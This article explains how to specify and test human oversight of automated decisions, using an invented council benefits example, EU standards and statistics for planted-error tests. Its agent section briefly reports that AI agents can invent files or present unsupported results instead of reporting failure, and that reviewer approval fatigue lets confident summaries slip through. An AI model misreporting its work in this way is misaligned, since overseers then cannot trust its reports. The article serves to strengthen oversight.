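As an example, suppose a city council uses software to flag housing-benefit claims that look overpaid because the claimant seems to have undeclared income. A benefits officer then decides whether to stop the payments. (The council and its figures are invented.)

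### What to write down

| Question | Vague answer | Testable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision waits for the reviewer? | "Staff stay in control" | No payment stops until a named officer has decided |
| What does the reviewer see besides the software's output? | "All relevant information" | Bank statements, payroll records and the claimant's reply |
| How much time is there? | "Enough" | 15 minutes a file, at most 25 files a day |
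| What skill does the reviewer need? | "Trained staff" | A year of deciding claims without the software, and practice on its known mistakes |
| Can the reviewer refuse? | "Officers can override" | Yes, without a manager's approval and with no target for agreement |
| How much effort does each answer take? | "There is an override button" | Either decision needs one sentence citing a document |
| What if nobody responds? | (no answer) | Payments continue, and a second officer gets the file after five days |
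| Who can suspend the software? | "Management" | The head of benefits or her deputy, on the same day |

The officer needs evidence that does not come from the software. If the software has matched a claimant to the payroll record of someone else with the same name, an officer who sees only that record will probably agree with the flag. The claimant's reply could reveal the mistake.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgment. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The caseload limit also needs a rule for busy periods. Four officers can handle 100 files a day, so if the software flags 130 a day, the backlog will reach 600 files after 20 working days. Managers will then be tempted to cut the 15 minutes per file. The specification could instead require them to bring in more officers or raise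 the software's threshold. A higher threshold would miss some overpayments, but officers would still have 15 minutes for each file they review.

Formal authority to override a system can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The software let advisers change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

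Unequal effort has a similar effect. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a six-minute form, an officer who rejects ten flags a day spends an hour a day on forms. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes the incentive to agree, though it adds a little work to every file.

The default action when nobody responds should depend on which mistake is worse. The council can usually recover an overpayment, but a family that loses its housing benefit by mistake may fall behind on the rent, so continuing to pay is the safer default. A bank that suspects a stolen card might reasonably choose the opposite and hold the payment.

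Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting such arrangements and have tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they filled it in for the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The council can avoid this by naming one officer for each decision, even if a colleague also looks at the file.

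An officer can reject one strange flag without knowing that hundreds of others have the same fault, so someone who sees the overall figures needs the power to suspend the software. In the template's medical example, the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

### The European standard on oversight

Technical standards should eventually supply some of this detail for the EU AI Act. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, described a single planned standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it into three parts, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three as under development. EN 18229-1 now covers only logging, as the title of the May draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness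 framework* (2026) shows.

Human oversight has moved to EN 18229-3, which the German standards institute, DIN, published as a draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The first such standard for high-risk AI, announced on 19 October, concerns quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

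The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) overlaps with the council's specification. It has headings for the time available to react, overload, and disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Testing for this bias would be a useful addition to Article 14, which mentions only awareness.

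The draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. The maker of the council's software could test its screens on volunteers, but the council itself would have to test whether officers in a busy office really get 15 minutes per file.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods for checking compliance. The least demanding is a checklist. An auditor might ask whether there is a stop button, whether reviewers have had adequate training and whether they know about their tendency to trust the system too much. The most demanding are studies in which reviewers do the job for a set period while researchers count the errors they catch, or experiments that compare several designs.

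| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The safeguards exist | Whether reviewers catch errors | An auditor's time |
| Planted errors | How many known errors reviewers catch | Whether real errors are harder to spot | Preparing and reviewing test files |
| Random audit | How many errors remain in real work | Why reviewers missed them | A second expert judgment on each file |
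| Experiment comparing designs | Whether one design leads to better review | Whether the result holds elsewhere | Researchers and many reviewers |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But an ineffective human check can easily pass a checklist. For instance, the physicians in Pakistan who were misled by planted errors would have met the checklist's training requirement. It would be better to require a test wherever a mistake could do serious harm, even when the checklist is fully met.

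When the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed mandatory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. If a test showed that oversight failed to prevent harm, the organisation could not rely on it. The main objection is cost. Langer and colleagues note that such studies need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that small businesses may struggle even to work out what the law requires.

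They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. Setting the pass mark before the test is a simple precaution. The council would also have to define in advance what counts as an error. Some questions, such as whether a claimant had undeclared income, have a correct answer, even if it is hard to find. There may be no correct answer to whether one job applicant is better than another, in which case a test would measure only how often reviewers agree with a chosen panel of experts.

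### Why an override rate says little

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show whether they reject the right ones. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Officers could produce that figure by rejecting only the wrong recommendations of a tool that is right 95% of the time, or by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random.

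Two other rates distinguish these possibilities. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose two of the council's officers each review 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct flags rejected | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
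| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 40 | 180 |

The officers have identical override rates, but Officer B rejects right and wrong flags equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. Officer B's decisions leave more errors than the 100 the software made.

If a is the share of outputs that are right, r the catch rate and h the wrongful rejection rate, then

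override rate = (1 − a) × r + a × h

The override rate therefore depends on the software as well as the reviewer. If an update made 98% of flags correct, Officer A's rate would fall from 10% to about 4%, even if A worked as before. A manager who saw only the lower rate might conclude that A had stopped paying attention.

A reviewer can also reject a wrong output and still make the wrong decision. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both. When there are more than two possible answers, as in a diagnosis, a test should record separately whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether they replaced it with the correct answer.

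### A test with planted errors

To measure both rates, the council could take 500 closed claims that investigators have checked thoroughly. It would give 100 of them wrong flags and 400 correct ones, change the names and dates, and mix them with 1,000 ordinary files over three weeks. The officers would know that some files are tests, but not which ones. The computer system would prevent any decision on a test file from affecting a real claimant.

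Suppose the officers reject 62 of the 100 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 62%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 52% to 71%. The officers would fail a pass mark of 70%, but their true catch rate could be high enough to pass, or barely above half. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 360 planted errors.

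Even if officers catch all 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 6%, because someone who misses 6% of errors has a 0.94^50, or roughly 5%, chance of catching all 50. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of planted errors. Showing that officers miss fewer than 1% of errors would therefore take about 300 planted errors with none missed.

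These calculations treat the errors as independent. If four officers see 25 errors each and one misses nearly all of hers, the average is a poor estimate of the other three officers' catch rates. Individual results are much less certain than the combined result. For example, an officer who catches six errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

The 400 correct flags are necessary because an officer who rejected every flag would catch every planted error. If officers reject 28 of the correct flags, the wrongful rejection rate is 7%. Reviewing all 500 test files at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours.

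### What airports do

Airports use Threat Image Projection to test the screeners who check X-ray images of luggage. Software inserts a realistic but fake threat, such as a gun, into the images at unpredictable times. The screener must respond as though it were real and then learns immediately whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique to keep reviewers alert, because vigilance tends to fall when problems are rare.

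That benefit also weakens the method as a measurement. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags a shift and one bag in a million contains a real weapon. The screener would see one about every four or five years. If the software adds a fictional weapon to one bag in 200, the screener sees five every shift and has much more reason to keep looking. The score therefore applies to screeners who expect regular tests. An airport that turned the system on only for an annual assessment would probably overestimate how well its screeners perform during the rest of the year.

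In the council's test, the distortion should be modest, because the test files raise the share of wrong flags only from 10% in ordinary work to about 13%. If the software were normally wrong only 1% of the time, the same test would raise the share to about 7%. Officers might then become more suspicious and reject correct flags more often.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. If the test files have unusual dates or a slightly different layout, officers may learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real mistakes. Managers would make this worse by ranking officers on their scores. The council can try to limit the problem by using real past mistakes and changing the test files often, but it still needs to compare the test results with ordinary work.

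### Auditing ordinary decisions

A random audit uses real cases instead of artificial errors. Suppose officers handle 10,000 flags in a year, accepting 8,750 and rejecting 1,250. An auditor re-examines 300 files from each group without seeing the software's output or the officer's decision. Among the accepted flags, 18 (6%) are wrong, which implies about 525 in the whole group. Among the rejected flags, 144 (48%) are wrong, which implies that officers correctly rejected about 600.

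The catch rate in ordinary work is therefore about 600 out of 1,125, or 53%. That is lower than the 62% for planted errors, which may have been easier to spot. But the number of wrong flags among the accepted files is uncertain, and with that uncertainty alone, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 64%. Because that range includes 62%, planted and real errors could be equally hard to spot. If each re-examination takes an hour, the audit requires 600 hours of work, nearly five times as much as the planted-error test.

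As the EDPS points out, an audit does not help people whose files are not in the sample. The council could reduce this problem by looking for the cause of each mistake. If a wrong flag came from a mixed-up payroll record, staff could search all the accepted files for the same mix-up.

A purely random sample may also contain too few people from a small group. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, only about 15 of the 300 accepted files will be theirs. The auditor can examine extra files from this group, as long as they count for less in the overall estimate. The EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

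### Comparing the reviewer with the software alone

Walter's simplest test compares the results of human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. The council already knows what would have happened, because it knows which claims the software flagged. The officers changed the outcome only in files where they rejected a flag, so the audit of those files is enough to judge their net effect.

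The officers correctly rejected about 600 flags and wrongly rejected about 650, so the council would have made about 50 fewer errors without them. But wrongly stopping a family's rent money is probably much worse than continuing an overpayment for a few months. If it is more than about 1.1 times as bad (650 divided by 600), the officers do more good than harm.

To find out whether the software helps the officers, the council would also have to measure how well they decide alone. It could give them a random mixture of flagged and unflagged claims without the software's results. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having the person and system together produce better results than either could alone. The council should decide which standard it expects officers to meet before it sees the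 figures.

In some settings, the comparison with the software alone is much harder. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. Studies also have mixed results. Walter cites research suggesting that if US judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to jail with no loss of public safety. He also cites a study of a real workplace in which staff overruled many erroneous recommendations. An organisation therefore cannot tell from this research whether its own reviewers help.

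### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should repeat these tests. Retesting on a fixed date is a sensible minimum, but the council should also retest after a software update, a new threshold, a change in the kind of claims it receives, or a large turnover of staff. It should do the same when caseloads exceed the specified limit, because a result from officers with 15 minutes per file does not apply to officers with five.

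Between full tests, the council could plant 20 errors a month and investigate if officers catch eight or fewer. If the catch rate stayed at 62%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the rate fell to 40%, there would be an investigation in about 60% of months. The head of benefits could then suspend the software, or reduce the number of flags, while staff looked for the cause.

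### Supervising an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing which tools to use and acting on the results. An agent might search payroll records, email the claimant, interpret the reply, update the file and stop the payments, instead of just flagging the claim. A reviewer has many places to intervene and far more to read.

Suppose each claim takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it completes 0.99^20, or 82%, of claims without a mistake. An officer who approved every step and caught 62% of the mistakes would raise this to about 93%. But 50 claims a day would require 1,000 approvals, which would take more than eight hours even at 30 seconds each.

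People do not keep up that level of attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop looking closely at what they approve. They recommend asking for explicit approval before consequential actions, with clear limits on what the agent may do without it. If the council's officers had to approve only the email to the claimant and the decision to stop payments, they would have 100 approvals a day and could spend five minutes on each.

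Reviewers can also check a batch of related actions after the agent has finished a unit of work. This makes it easier to see how the actions fit together, but an early mistake may be hard to notice if everything after it is consistent with it. If the agent chose the wrong payroll record in its second step, the email, the file and the recommendation could all match. To catch this, the officer would need to see the original record as well as the agent's summary.

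Even expert users rely on such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a study in which Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers often treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but a plan doesn't show what the agent actually did. Agents can also invent files or present unsupported results instead of reporting a failure. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an agent's account with the raw log of its actions. They suggest testing the agent with impossible tasks, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted, to see whether it reports that it cannot do them.

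A planted-error test must change too. The council could plant a wrong payroll record in the second step and note when the officer finds it. The error should count as caught only if the officer stops the agent before it takes a harmful action. If the officer finds the error in the final report, after the claimant has lost a payment, it should count as missed.

Organisations can also watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge staff. Reviews might also get shorter because an officer has become more skilled, so a change in timing doesn't prove that attention has slipped, but it is a reason to run a planted-error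 test.

Developers might make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. Tired reviewers may approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agent would then learn to produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but have not measured it. Their paper draws on earlier research and does not test its proposed remedies on people supervising agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions.

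*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* provides some evidence of what supervision is like over a longer period. For three months, eight tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. They found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made a difference. New filters made the task more interesting by letting them choose which conversations to review, and they valued a feature for sharing examples with colleagues. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

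The study is small, and the assistant answered questions instead of carrying out multi-step tasks. Still, anyone who reviews an agent's logs could face the same problem. A specification should therefore describe how reviewers will learn what happened after they intervened. This would also give them the kind of feedback that improved decisions in the experiment Walter describes.

Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents work together, and suggest that such systems may need limits built in before use. For example, the council could deny its agents permission to stop payments, so that an officer would have to do it in a separate system.
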